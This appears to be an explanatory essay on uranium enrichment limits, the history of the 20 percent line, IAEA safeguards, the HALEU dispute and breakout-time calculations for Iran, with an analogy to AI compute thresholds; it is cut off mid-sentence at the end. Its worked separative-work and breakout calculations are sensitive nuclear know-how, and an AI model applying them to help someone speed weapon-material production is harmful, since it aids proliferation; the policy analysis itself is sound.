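# Uranium enrichment caps and breakout time, and whether AI has a comparable dividing line

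## What enrichment is and what the limits measure

Uranium enrichment raises the share of one isotope, uranium-235, in a quantity of uranium. Power stations run on lightly enriched uranium and nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium, but the same machines can make both. Governments have therefore tried to separate peaceful from dangerous work by capping the level of enrichment, the stock of enriched uranium and the number of machines. The best-known example is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal in which Iran agreed with six world powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to hold no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from sanctions. American negotiators wanted limits under which Iran would need at least a year to produce the uranium for one bomb.

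Some people who work on AI policy would like a similar line for AI, a number below which anyone may build a system and above which special rules or a ban would apply. Whether a number could divide AI this way depends a good deal on what the uranium limits measure and why they work as well as they do.

### Two isotopes

Isotopes are variants of one element that differ in their number of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. The two are hard to separate because their chemistry is practically identical, but their nuclei behave very differently. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself because it absorbs too many neutrons without splitting.

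Most power reactors use ordinary water to slow neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the fuel needs to contain only 3 to 5 percent of it. A weapon depends on fast neutrons, so its uranium must contain a much higher percentage. Specialists use these names for the grades.

| Name | Share of uranium-235 | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7 percent | Raw material for enrichment; fuel for a few reactor types |
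| Low-enriched uranium (LEU) | Less than 20 percent | Power-reactor fuel, mostly 3 to 5 percent |
| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), the upper part of the LEU range | 10 to just under 20 percent | Some advanced reactor designs |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20 percent or more | Some research and naval reactors |
| Weapon-grade uranium, the upper part of the HEU range | About 90 percent or more | Nuclear weapons; some research and naval reactors |

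As the last two rows show, the grades do not match the uses exactly. Some research reactors use weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 percent, to make medical isotopes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021).

Enrichment matters for bombs because it affects critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons escape through the surface of any lump of uranium, and a bigger lump loses a smaller fraction of them. Uranium-238 absorbs others, so the lower the enrichment, the more material a chain reaction needs. The amount rises steeply at low enrichments. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2006* (2006), it becomes infinite at 6 percent, so no quantity of uranium below that enrichment can sustain a fast chain reaction. A 1954 memorandum by an American official,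 which Brown and Glaser traced and analysed in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), put the threshold at about 5 percent.

This floor is the only sharp physical boundary, and ordinary reactor fuel sits at or below it. The 20 percent line between LEU and HEU is well above it and dates back to American export policy in the 1950s. The panel reports that weapon designers consider a device impractical below 20 percent because it would need so much material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) disputes this for HALEU, which it considers usable in a weapon in larger quantities.

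### Centrifuges and separative work

The two isotopes differ in mass by little more than 1 percent, and centrifuges use that difference to separate them. Operators feed uranium into the plant as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in tall cylinders at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands in a chain called a cascade, passing the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back. Enriched product comes out at one end and depleted uranium, the "tails", at the other.

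The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes. The work per kilogram of product depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the tails, not on the type of machine. The SWU is not a unit of weight or energy, and an efficient plant uses much less electricity than a wasteful one to do the same separative work.

In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren gives examples that assume tails of 0.3 percent. Making 1 kg of 5 percent reactor fuel from natural uranium takes about 12 kg of feed and 7.3 SWU. Making 1 kg of 93 percent uranium, the grade often cited as ideal for weapons, takes 232 kg of feed and 202 SWU. But an operator who starts from the 5 percent fuel needs only about 20 kg of it and a further 58 SWU, because making that fuel already took 71 percent of the work.

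This is easier to see by counting atoms than by comparing percentages, since 5 seems far from 93. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while 5 percent fuel has only 19. Most of the unwanted material is already gone, so the centrifuges have far less gas left to process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that about 90 percent of the effort is complete by 20 percent enrichment. A country that holds a stock of enriched uranium therefore has a head start, because part of the work is already done.

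An enrichment plant built to fuel power reactors therefore also has a great deal of capacity for weapons. A large reactor uses about 20,000 kg of 5 percent fuel a year. Holdren calculates that enriching this fuel takes 146,000 SWU, or about 2,900 modern Western centrifuges running continuously. One of the more efficient kinds of bomb uses about 25 kg of 93 percent uranium, which takes about 5,000 SWU to produce, so the plant that serves one reactor could enrich enough for nearly 30 such bombs a year. Its owners would have to rearrange the cascades first, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials warned in 2006 that a country could convert a plant quickly, or build a second, small one in parallel that would be difficult to detect.

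Fueling a power reactor for a year takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's plants could deliver an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little for the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr, which needs about 150,000 and runs on Russian fuel. Yet even the lower figure would be enough for about 12 bombs a year, starting from natural uranium. Capacity alone is therefore a poor dividing line, because a cap low enough to rule out even one bomb a year would leave a country with roughly a thirtieth of what one large reactor needs.

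### Safeguards and the significant quantity

Because the same machines can serve peaceful or military uses, someone has to monitor what their owners do with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, does this. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, put seals and cameras on equipment, and sample the surroundings for traces of undeclared work. The agency aims to provide credible assurance, though not certainty, and to deter cheating through the risk of early detection.

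The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to set how much missing material should cause alarm. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during processing. For HEU it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, which at weapon grade means about 27 kg of uranium. For LEU it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 1,500 kg of uranium at 5 percent.

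The significant quantity is a planning figure for inspections. People often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb, as George Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For plutonium, the other main bomb material, the IAEA's value is 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that if the IAEA halved its value, inspectors would have to come about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so cost as well as physics keeps the figure where it is.

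The LEU value looks high by Holdren's numbers. An operator could turn about 530 kg of 5 percent uranium into weapon-grade uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. That is little more than a third of the 1,500 kg that counts as one significant quantity of LEU. Calculations of how fast a country could make a bomb use the 25 kg figure.

To set the time, the agency first estimated how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon. The glossary's estimates are seven to ten days for HEU already in metal form, one to three weeks for HEU compounds, and three to twelve months for LEU. They are based on the pessimistic assumption that the country has already built and tested everything else. Under the matching detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, inspectors should discover a diversion of unirradiated HEU or plutonium within one month, of the same materials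 in irradiated fuel within three months, and of LEU or natural uranium within a year. The agency may relax these goals for a state in which it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

An advisory group proposed the values behind these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the group did not intend them as requirements. The agency was still using the goals in July 2025, when it wrote to Iran that its goal for one significant quantity of HEU was one month and that a check of Iran's declared stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). One month is longer than the agency's own estimate of the time a prepared country would need to make weapon parts from HEU, so inspectors could meet the goal and still arrive too late.

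The difficulty is greater with LEU, because the time depends on how many centrifuges the country has. Analysts use the term breakout time for how long it would take to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from a given stock and set of centrifuges. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated Iran's at about three months. A goal of finding missing LEU within a year is little help if the country can produce a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium in three months.

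Limits on enrichment slow the country down, so that inspectors have time to notice and governments have time to act. The permitted enrichment level determines how much work remains on each kilogram, the permitted stock determines how much partly enriched material is on hand, and the number and type of centrifuges determine how fast the country can finish enriching it. None of the three means much without the other two. Together they measure how long the country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

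### How AI developers count computing

AI has quantities that look similar. The systems are mostly large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training software adjusts the numbers after each batch to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance with examples of good answers or practice on problems that a computer can mark. Improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review.

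Both stages consist of arithmetic operations that developers can count. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, in 2025, according to the same review, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

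Speed is a separate quantity, written FLOP/s, for operations per second. It describes equipment, whereas a total in FLOP describes a finished job, and a rule that confused the two would make no sense. Analysts often state the capacity of a data centre as a number of H100s, after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, and convert other chips into their H100 equivalent. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. At that rate, a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000, running at 40 percent of its top speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, would take about 29 days.

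This is the same kind of calculation as Holdren's. Training compute corresponds to separative work, FLOP/s corresponds to a plant's yearly capacity in SWU, and dividing the total by the rate gives a time. A regulator could in principle limit either one, or could instead test what the finished model can do. But given the same feed and tails, 202 SWU yields a kilogram of 93 percent uranium in any plant, and uranium at that enrichment is known to be usable in nuclear weapons. It is much less clear whether we can infer anything as definite about an AI model from 10^26 FLOP, or from any other number a regulator might pick.

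## How 20 percent became the dividing line

The line between LEU and HEU began as an export rule for small research reactors. In December 1953, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology and enriched uranium with other countries for peaceful use. This was a sharp change from the Truman administration, which had tried to keep the American monopoly on atomic weapons for as long as possible. Brown and Glaser describe several motives. Eisenhower wanted to calm public dread of the atom at home and present a peaceful side of American nuclear policy abroad. There was also a commercial motive, since a country that bought an American research reactor might later buy an American power reactor.

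In May 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the American Secretary of State that spreading power reactors around the world would increase the amount of material available for weapons. That August the US National Security Council backed the export of research reactors and their fuel, but specified that the fuel should be "of less than weapons grade", a term nobody had yet defined.

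### The Hafstad memorandum

Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had the job of defining which enrichments counted as weapon quality. He noted in a 1954 memorandum that no official ruling existed. According to Brown and Glaser's reconstruction, he started from the principle that no foreign country should receive enough material for even one small nuclear explosive. A supplier can apply that principle by limiting the fuel's enrichment, its quantity, or both.

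Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had reported that 10 percent uranium was unsuitable for any practical weapon, though Hafstad could not say exactly where above 10 percent the danger began. The memorandum therefore treats uranium up to 10 percent as safe in any quantity. Between 10 and 20 percent, the limit on a country's total holdings fell as enrichment rose, from about 100 kg at 10 percent to 31 kg at 20 percent, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*. Hafstad advised against exporting anything above 20 percent. He conceded that a country holding the maximum might in theory build one small weapon, but said this would "require the utmost ingenuity".

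Although 10 percent enrichment was considered safe in any quantity, Brown and Glaser conclude that Hafstad chose 20 percent to protect reactor performance and cost, and added the limit on quantity to offset the extra risk. American research reactors ran on 93 percent fuel, which allows a compact core and an intense supply of neutrons for uses such as making medical isotopes. With 20 percent fuel, a reactor would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than the American ones used, and Hafstad expected no large sacrifice in cost or usefulness. The AEC worried that still lower enrichments would make the reactors more expensive.

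Hafstad considered uranium enriched to just under 20 percent acceptable because each country would have so little of it. The memorandum therefore does not support the claim that such uranium is harmless.

### How the mass limit disappeared

Hafstad misjudged the demand. The memorandum proposed an initial allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235 for all foreign customers, which was supposed to supply "three to perhaps fifty" reactors. Hafstad assumed that most buyers would want very low-powered reactors and could make do with 10 percent fuel if necessary. Many of them preferred the full 20 percent, partly because American firms were selling larger reactors modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho. A typical one held 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent uranium in its core. A single such reactor used up most of a country's 31 kg, not counting the fuel for the next loading or the spent fuel in storage.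 Germany and Japan, which were building more than one facility, would soon have exceeded the ceiling.

In 1958 the United States gave up the enrichment limit too and began to export weapon-grade uranium. Hafstad's ceiling would have allowed each country too little of this fuel to run a research reactor in the megawatt range. HEU quickly became the standard fuel, and operators converted most existing reactors to it from LEU. American exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 alone and a total of almost 18 tonnes by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported HEU-fuelled reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes this to competition for allies, and reports that the two powers supplied reactors with weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons.

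India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation a top concern again. The United States revived the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports and, in 1978, set up a programme to develop LEU fuels so that existing research reactors could stop using HEU. But officials did not revive the other half of the original rule, which limited how much 20 percent uranium a country could have. Brown and Glaser found no sign that anyone reconsidered it.

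Fear of nuclear terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 gave the conversion programme new urgency. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons and works against their spread, now manages it. By NNSA's count, a reactor at Kyoto University recently became the 111th worldwide to convert from HEU or shut down. The agency called the reactor's switch to HALEU a nonproliferation success.

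The remaining reactors are hard to convert because many have unusual cores and performance requirements that no approved LEU fuel can meet, according to NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. Conversions were already taking much longer than expected a decade ago, according to the National Academies' *Report Affirms the Goal of Elimination of Civilian Use of Highly Enriched* (2016). A committee of the academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended that civilian reactors using weapon-grade fuel switch to a less enriched grade of HEU until a suitable LEU fuel was available. Judged strictly by the 20 percent line, this would achieve nothing because the fuel would still be HEU, but the committee evidently thought a large reduction in enrichment was worthwhile.

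### From export rule to definition

Meanwhile, the 20 percent figure also entered security regulations. In the mid-1960s the AEC commissioned a study to help it decide how American companies should account for and guard nuclear material. The rules that eventually followed exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by then the regulator of civilian nuclear power, adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its rule on physical protection.

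The details remain classified, so it is unclear why regulators dropped the concern about quantity. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, suggest plausible reasons. HALEU was rare, and no single research reactor held enough of it for a practical weapon. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. The AEC also took its view of safeguards from a panel of industry representatives who expected future reactors to run on plutonium. Plutonium is a much more attractive bomb material, so HALEU may have looked like a minor problem. The expected shift to plutonium never happened, because uranium turned out to be more plentiful than predicted.

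The IAEA went further than the American regulators. It classes uranium below 20 percent as "indirect use material", defined as material that must be enriched further or transmuted into another element before it can be made into a nuclear explosive. Brown and Glaser note that this does not entirely agree with the 1954 analysis. Hafstad would have let a country hold 31 kg of uranium at 20 percent. The IAEA's significant quantity for LEU is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 380 kg of uranium just below 20 percent, which is twelve times Hafstad's limit.

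Over the years the qualifications dropped away. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA described 20 percent as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons. When NNSA (2006) announced the conversion of a reactor at Texas A&M University, it said that LEU "is not suitable for use in a nuclear weapon". Hafstad had written that only about uranium enriched up to 10 percent.

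The 20 percent limit ignores quantity. This did little harm while HALEU was used only in research reactors, because the quantities were small.

### The HALEU dispute

New power reactor designs have changed how much HALEU is needed. Many of the smaller or less conventional designs need uranium enriched beyond the usual 3 to 5 percent. According to Kemp and colleagues, most designers favour 19.75 percent because extra uranium-235 eases almost every constraint and governments discourage anything higher. Maize reports in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that TerraPower's Natrium reactor would use fuel averaging 18.5 percent, while Oklo's smaller Aurora reactor would use 19.75 percent. The cores of the designs that the American government supports would contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

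In 2018 the US nuclear industry's lobbying organisation asked the government to make more than a hundred tons of HALEU available each year by the late 2020s. Congress has since provided billions of dollars to develop a supply. The Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build production capacity, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In the meantime, the department is allocating HALEU from government sources. Its third round of allocations, in July 2026, went to NASA for a planned nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to Radiant Industries for a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

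Kemp, a nuclear security specialist at MIT, and four co-authors think this expansion is dangerous. The co-authors include Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, and Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Using published data, the group estimated that the practical minimum enrichment for a weapon is about 12 percent, well inside the LEU range, and that a single power reactor might contain enough HALEU for a bomb. They also cited J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that HALEU was usable in weapons down to 10 percent.

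Kemp and colleagues worry mainly that governments could build a bomb with little warning. Few countries have the technology to enrich ordinary reactor fuel to weapon grade, and those that do need time for it. If HALEU is directly usable in a weapon, a country with enough of it can skip enrichment and would be, they write, "only days away from a bomb". They recommend keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment, and want operators to guard large quantities as closely as HEU if reactors continue to use higher enrichments. They also asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review of the results, because the Department of Energy is promoting HALEU and is therefore not a neutral judge.

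Within weeks, Cosgrove and Read (2024) replied to the article on the physics in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They argue that the estimate rests on a formula meant for much more highly enriched material, whose simplifications probably fail for HALEU. They point out that the same formula, if used anyway, would predict a large explosion from 6 percent uranium, which Kemp's group itself regards as impractical. They also reread Mark's testimony and found it more guarded. Mark said that one could imagine such a weapon "on paper" down to 10 percent, but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous". He also objected to dividing uranium into two black-and-white classes, and was willing to consider 50 percent fuel for research reactors when the proposal before Congress was 20 percent.

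This weakens the case for 12 percent as a precise figure. But it does not justify 20 percent, and Cosgrove and Read do not say that it does. They accept that any uranium with a finite critical mass could explode in theory, but they think a HALEU weapon would be very difficult to make. Kemp's group thinks the difficulty is manageable. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement from published sources. People with access to classified work could presumably narrow it, and Cosgrove and Read agree that those people should say more.

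There is more public evidence about what a lower cap would cost. Kemp's group wrote that many reactor designs could go ahead under a 10 to 12 percent limit "with only modest economic consequences". The only support they gave was the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which produce roughly 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity. Cosgrove and Read object that its findings do not carry over to other kinds of reactor, and they describe how the effects would differ:

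- Very small reactors lose many neutrons through the surface of the core, so the smallest sizes need high enrichment to work at all.
- Some reactors use TRISO fuel, tiny spheres of uranium inside protective layers that can withstand extreme temperatures in an accident. Larger reactors of this type should manage on less than 10 percent, but smaller ones would not be viable.
- Fast reactors such as Natrium do not slow their neutrons down. If they run on uranium, they need more than 12 percent.

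A cap would force builders of fast reactors to give up or switch to plutonium, their traditional fuel. Cosgrove and Read doubt that this would reduce the risk of proliferation. The switch would be a poor result for a safety rule, since plutonium is certainly usable in bombs and the uranium it replaced might not be.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, defended the existing rules in an open letter. It wrote that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone has tried to divert it. It also said the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium by itself, because countries had agreed on the present definitions through the IAEA. The society complained, as did Cosgrove and Read, that Kemp's group had asked for a scientific review while announcing what the review should find.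 The complaint is fair, because the group's article states that a key outcome of the review should be a lower limit.

The safety record is less persuasive. Research reactors used small amounts of HALEU, so their history is little evidence of what would happen if dozens of countries had tonnes of it. Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel made this point in January 2025 in an exchange of letters that Maize reports. They added that nuclear security is by treaty the responsibility of each state, and that the United States had acted ahead of other countries before, when it originally restricted HALEU exports to quantities too small for a weapon. The history supports this last point, since the definition that the society wants to leave to international agreement began as an American memorandum.

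### A suspended review and a proposed category

All parties to the argument wanted NNSA to assess the risk. Its head, Jill Hruby, responded on January 2, 2025 in a letter to *Science*, which the agency also published as *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025). Hruby wrote that NNSA and its laboratories had regularly evaluated HALEU, although their reports were largely classified, and that NNSA was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. She listed the type of reactor and the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form as important to the risk, but the 20 percent line accounts only for enrichment.

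The Trump administration took office later that month and suspended the study. By May, the study's future was uncertain, according to Lyman (2025), in *Trump's "wins" on nuclear power are losses for taxpayers and public safety*. A classified review might have determined how hard it would be to make a weapon from HALEU, but the question remains publicly unresolved while production expands.

The agency still presents HALEU as a gain for security. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from its nonproliferation office, says HALEU reduces the world's dependence on weapon-grade uranium and plutonium. The office makes some of it by diluting surplus HEU from the weapons programme. In March 2026 it also brought 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed research facility in Japan to the United States for use in new reactors. Hafstad's rule would have allowed Japan to hold only 31 kg at 20 percent.

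HALEU is on the safe side of the 20 percent line wherever it is used, but whether it is an improvement depends on the fuel it replaces. It makes the world safer when it replaces 93 percent enriched uranium in a research reactor. In a power reactor, it would replace 5 percent enriched uranium, which can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment.

Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, proposes a way to deal with the second case without banning the fuel. Security rules sort nuclear material into categories by how useful it would be to a bomb-maker. Guards must be able to prevent the theft of material in Category I, the highest, while the aim for Category II is to detect a theft early. HALEU never rises above Category II under American or international standards, however much a site contains. Lyman suggests that operators should protect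 any quantity containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235 (about 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment) in much the same way as Category I material. The analysis uses only public information, and it acknowledges reports from American national laboratories that call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical, though not impossible.

The proposal revives Hafstad's idea that the danger of this material depends on how much of it is in one place. It also avoids the main objection to a 10 to 12 percent cap, because fast reactors could still use the fuel they need if their owners paid for better protection. But that protection only addresses theft. It would not stop a government from making a bomb from its own reactor fuel, because the guards would work for that government.

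American regulators may be moving towards Lyman's view. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed a broad revision of security rules, citing efficiency. Lyman's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects to much of the proposal in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*. But it welcomes a provision that would require stronger protection of HALEU against theft, which it reads as an admission that the fuel is more dangerous than regulators had assumed.

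### What is physical and what is convention

Physics sets a floor at about 5 or 6 percent enrichment, below which a weapon is not possible. Above the floor, a weapon is harder to build at lower enrichment, and the difficulty rises very steeply near the floor. Neither side in the HALEU dispute questions this. There is no abrupt physical change at 20 percent. Uranium at 19.75 percent is practically the same material as uranium at 20.25 percent, although the first is legally LEU and the second is HEU.

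The exact number is a convention, and a different one would have been reasonable. Making a weapon gets gradually harder as enrichment falls, so anyone setting a limit has to decide how much difficulty is enough. That depends on how much material people will hold, who might misuse it and what peaceful uses the limit would rule out. For a few small research reactors, 20 percent with a limit on quantity was a sensible compromise. That does not show that 20 percent without a quantity limit is right for a large fleet of power reactors.

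Once a convention is in force, people adapt to it. Designers work right up to the limit, which is why so many plans specify 19.75 percent. A misplaced line therefore matters more than it would if enrichments were spread evenly across the range. People also forget where the number came from. Kemp and colleagues write that generations of nuclear professionals have mistaken a legal division for a technical one. Moving the line also becomes more expensive over time, as companies invest in reactors that comply with it.

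A fixed number still has advantages that a more accurate description of the risk would lack. Inspectors can measure enrichment, so governments that distrust each other can agree on whether a sample is above 20 percent even if they disagree about what its owner intends. Nobody had to argue over definitions when Iran enriched uranium to 20 and later to 60 percent. Higher enrichment also always makes a given amount of uranium more useful to a bomb-maker. A line in the wrong place is therefore too strict or too lax, but it never treats the less useful material as the greater risk.

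The 20 percent line cannot replace a limit on quantity. The JCPOA's negotiators limited the quantity of Iran's enriched uranium even though their cap on enrichment was already below the physical floor for a weapon. Iran had centrifuges and could have enriched the material further, so the danger depended on how long that would take.

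## How to calculate breakout time

Breakout time is the separation work still needed to turn the uranium a country has into the weapon-grade uranium it wants, divided by the work its centrifuges do in a year. Both amounts of work are measured in SWU.

Breakout time in years = SWU still needed ÷ (number of machines × SWU per machine per year)

The denominator of this fraction is simple to calculate once someone has counted the machines and estimated their output. The numerator depends on how much uranium the country starts with, how enriched that uranium is, and how much uranium-235 the operators are willing to discard. The usual goal is 27.8 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity.

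### The formula

An enrichment plant takes in feed and sends out product and waste. Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and f, p and w for the share of uranium-235 in each, written as a fraction, so that 90 percent is 0.9. Centrifuges neither create nor destroy uranium. The amounts going in and coming out must therefore balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235:

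F = P + W

fF = pP + wW

Together these equations give the feed that a certain amount of product requires:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where V is called the value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

In the value function, x is the share of uranium-235 in the material being valued, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. It is 1.76 at 90 percent enrichment, 4.87 for natural uranium and 5.77 for waste at 0.3 percent. Natural uranium has a high value because it is almost pure uranium-238. The formula calculates separative work as the total value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in.

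The physicist Paul Dirac introduced this measure in 1941. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, follows the derivation that Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls wrote a year later, but says he finds one of its steps impossible to explain. A centrifuge multiplies the ratio of light to heavy molecules by a small and nearly constant factor. This shifts the percentage noticeably in an even mixture, but hardly at all in one that is almost all uranium-238. The odd shape of V compensates for this difference, so that a machine does the same number of SWU per day wherever it sits in the plant. Analysts can therefore add up the output of thousands of machines without knowing what each one is doing.

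In *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) compares an enrichment plant to a water pump of fixed power. The pump can lift a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. Similarly, the plant can enrich a large amount of uranium slightly, for a reactor, or a small amount highly, for a bomb.

The formula gives the minimum work required. Real plants waste some work, for instance when streams of different enrichment mix, so they need more time than the formula implies.

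### From natural uranium to 90 percent

Suppose a country starts with natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and discards waste at 0.3 percent. The feed it needs is

F = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 6,067.3 kg

which leaves 6,039.5 kg of waste. The separative work is

SWU = (27.8 × 1.7578) + (6,039.5 × 5.7713) − (6,067.3 × 4.8689)

= 49 + 34,856 − 29,541 = 5,364

or about 5,360 SWU. The answer is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it pays to keep the decimals.

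The same formula works for a country that already has enriched uranium. Only the feed and the waste level change.

| Starting material | Waste level | Uranium needed at the start | SWU still needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711 percent | 0.3 percent | 6,067 kg | 5,360 | None |
| 3.67 percent | 0.711 percent | 839 kg | 1,460 | 73 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 147 kg | 290 | 95 percent |
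| 60 percent | 20 percent | 49 kg | 60 | 99 percent |

For each kind of enriched uranium in the table, the enrichment level of the waste matches that of the starting material one row up. Operators can therefore feed the waste back into an earlier stage of enrichment, so the work already done on it isn't lost. Matching the levels also makes the SWU for the separate stages add up to the SWU for direct enrichment. Producing 839 kg of 3.67 percent uranium from natural uranium takes 3,906 SWU, and enriching it to 90 percent takes another 1,458, which gives the same 5,364 SWU as the direct calculation.

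### Why most of the work comes early

The work falls so quickly because starting at a higher enrichment leaves much less unwanted material to remove. To make 28 kg of product from natural uranium, the plant has to remove about 6,040 kg of waste. Starting from 3.67 percent, it has to remove 811 kg, from 20 percent 119 kg, and from 60 percent 21 kg.

Enriching uranium from 3.67 to 20 percent takes about 1,170 separative work units (SWU), while enriching it from 60 to 90 percent takes about 60, even though the second step covers more percentage points.

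The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the work done by 20 percent enrichment at about 90 percent of the total, compared with 95 percent in the table. The difference comes from the assumed waste level. If the waste from the last stage is stripped down to 0.3 percent, that stage takes about 510 SWU, roughly a tenth of the total. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute gets nearly the same share with waste at 0.4 percent throughout. At that level, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67 percent and 18 from 19.75 percent. The 95 percent figure suits an operator who can reuse the richer waste or does not mind losing it, which is a reasonable assumption for a country in a hurry.

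At 60 percent enrichment, estimates of breakout time leave little room for dispute. In *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Princeton physicist Goldston (2026) applied the calculation to the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent that Iran held just before the attacks of June 2025. Producing that stock had taken about 55,330 SWU, and raising all of it to 90 percent would take only 564 more. Goldston estimated from IAEA data that one cascade of 175 newer Iranian centrifuges delivers 912 SWU a year. One such cascade would need 25 days to finish enriching the uranium for one bomb, which is about the same time as the 60 SWU in the table would take.

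### The JCPOA's numbers

The 2015 deal provides every input for the calculation except the output of each centrifuge. Its first annex, in the U.S. Senate's copy, allows Iran to enrich with 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it caps enrichment at 3.67 percent and the enriched stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride. About a third of that weight is fluorine, so the stock contains 202.8 kg of uranium, according to *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020). Using 300 kg in the formula overstates the amount of uranium by almost half.

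An IR-1 did between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year in practice, according to Olli Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute. At 0.9 SWU, the permitted machines could do

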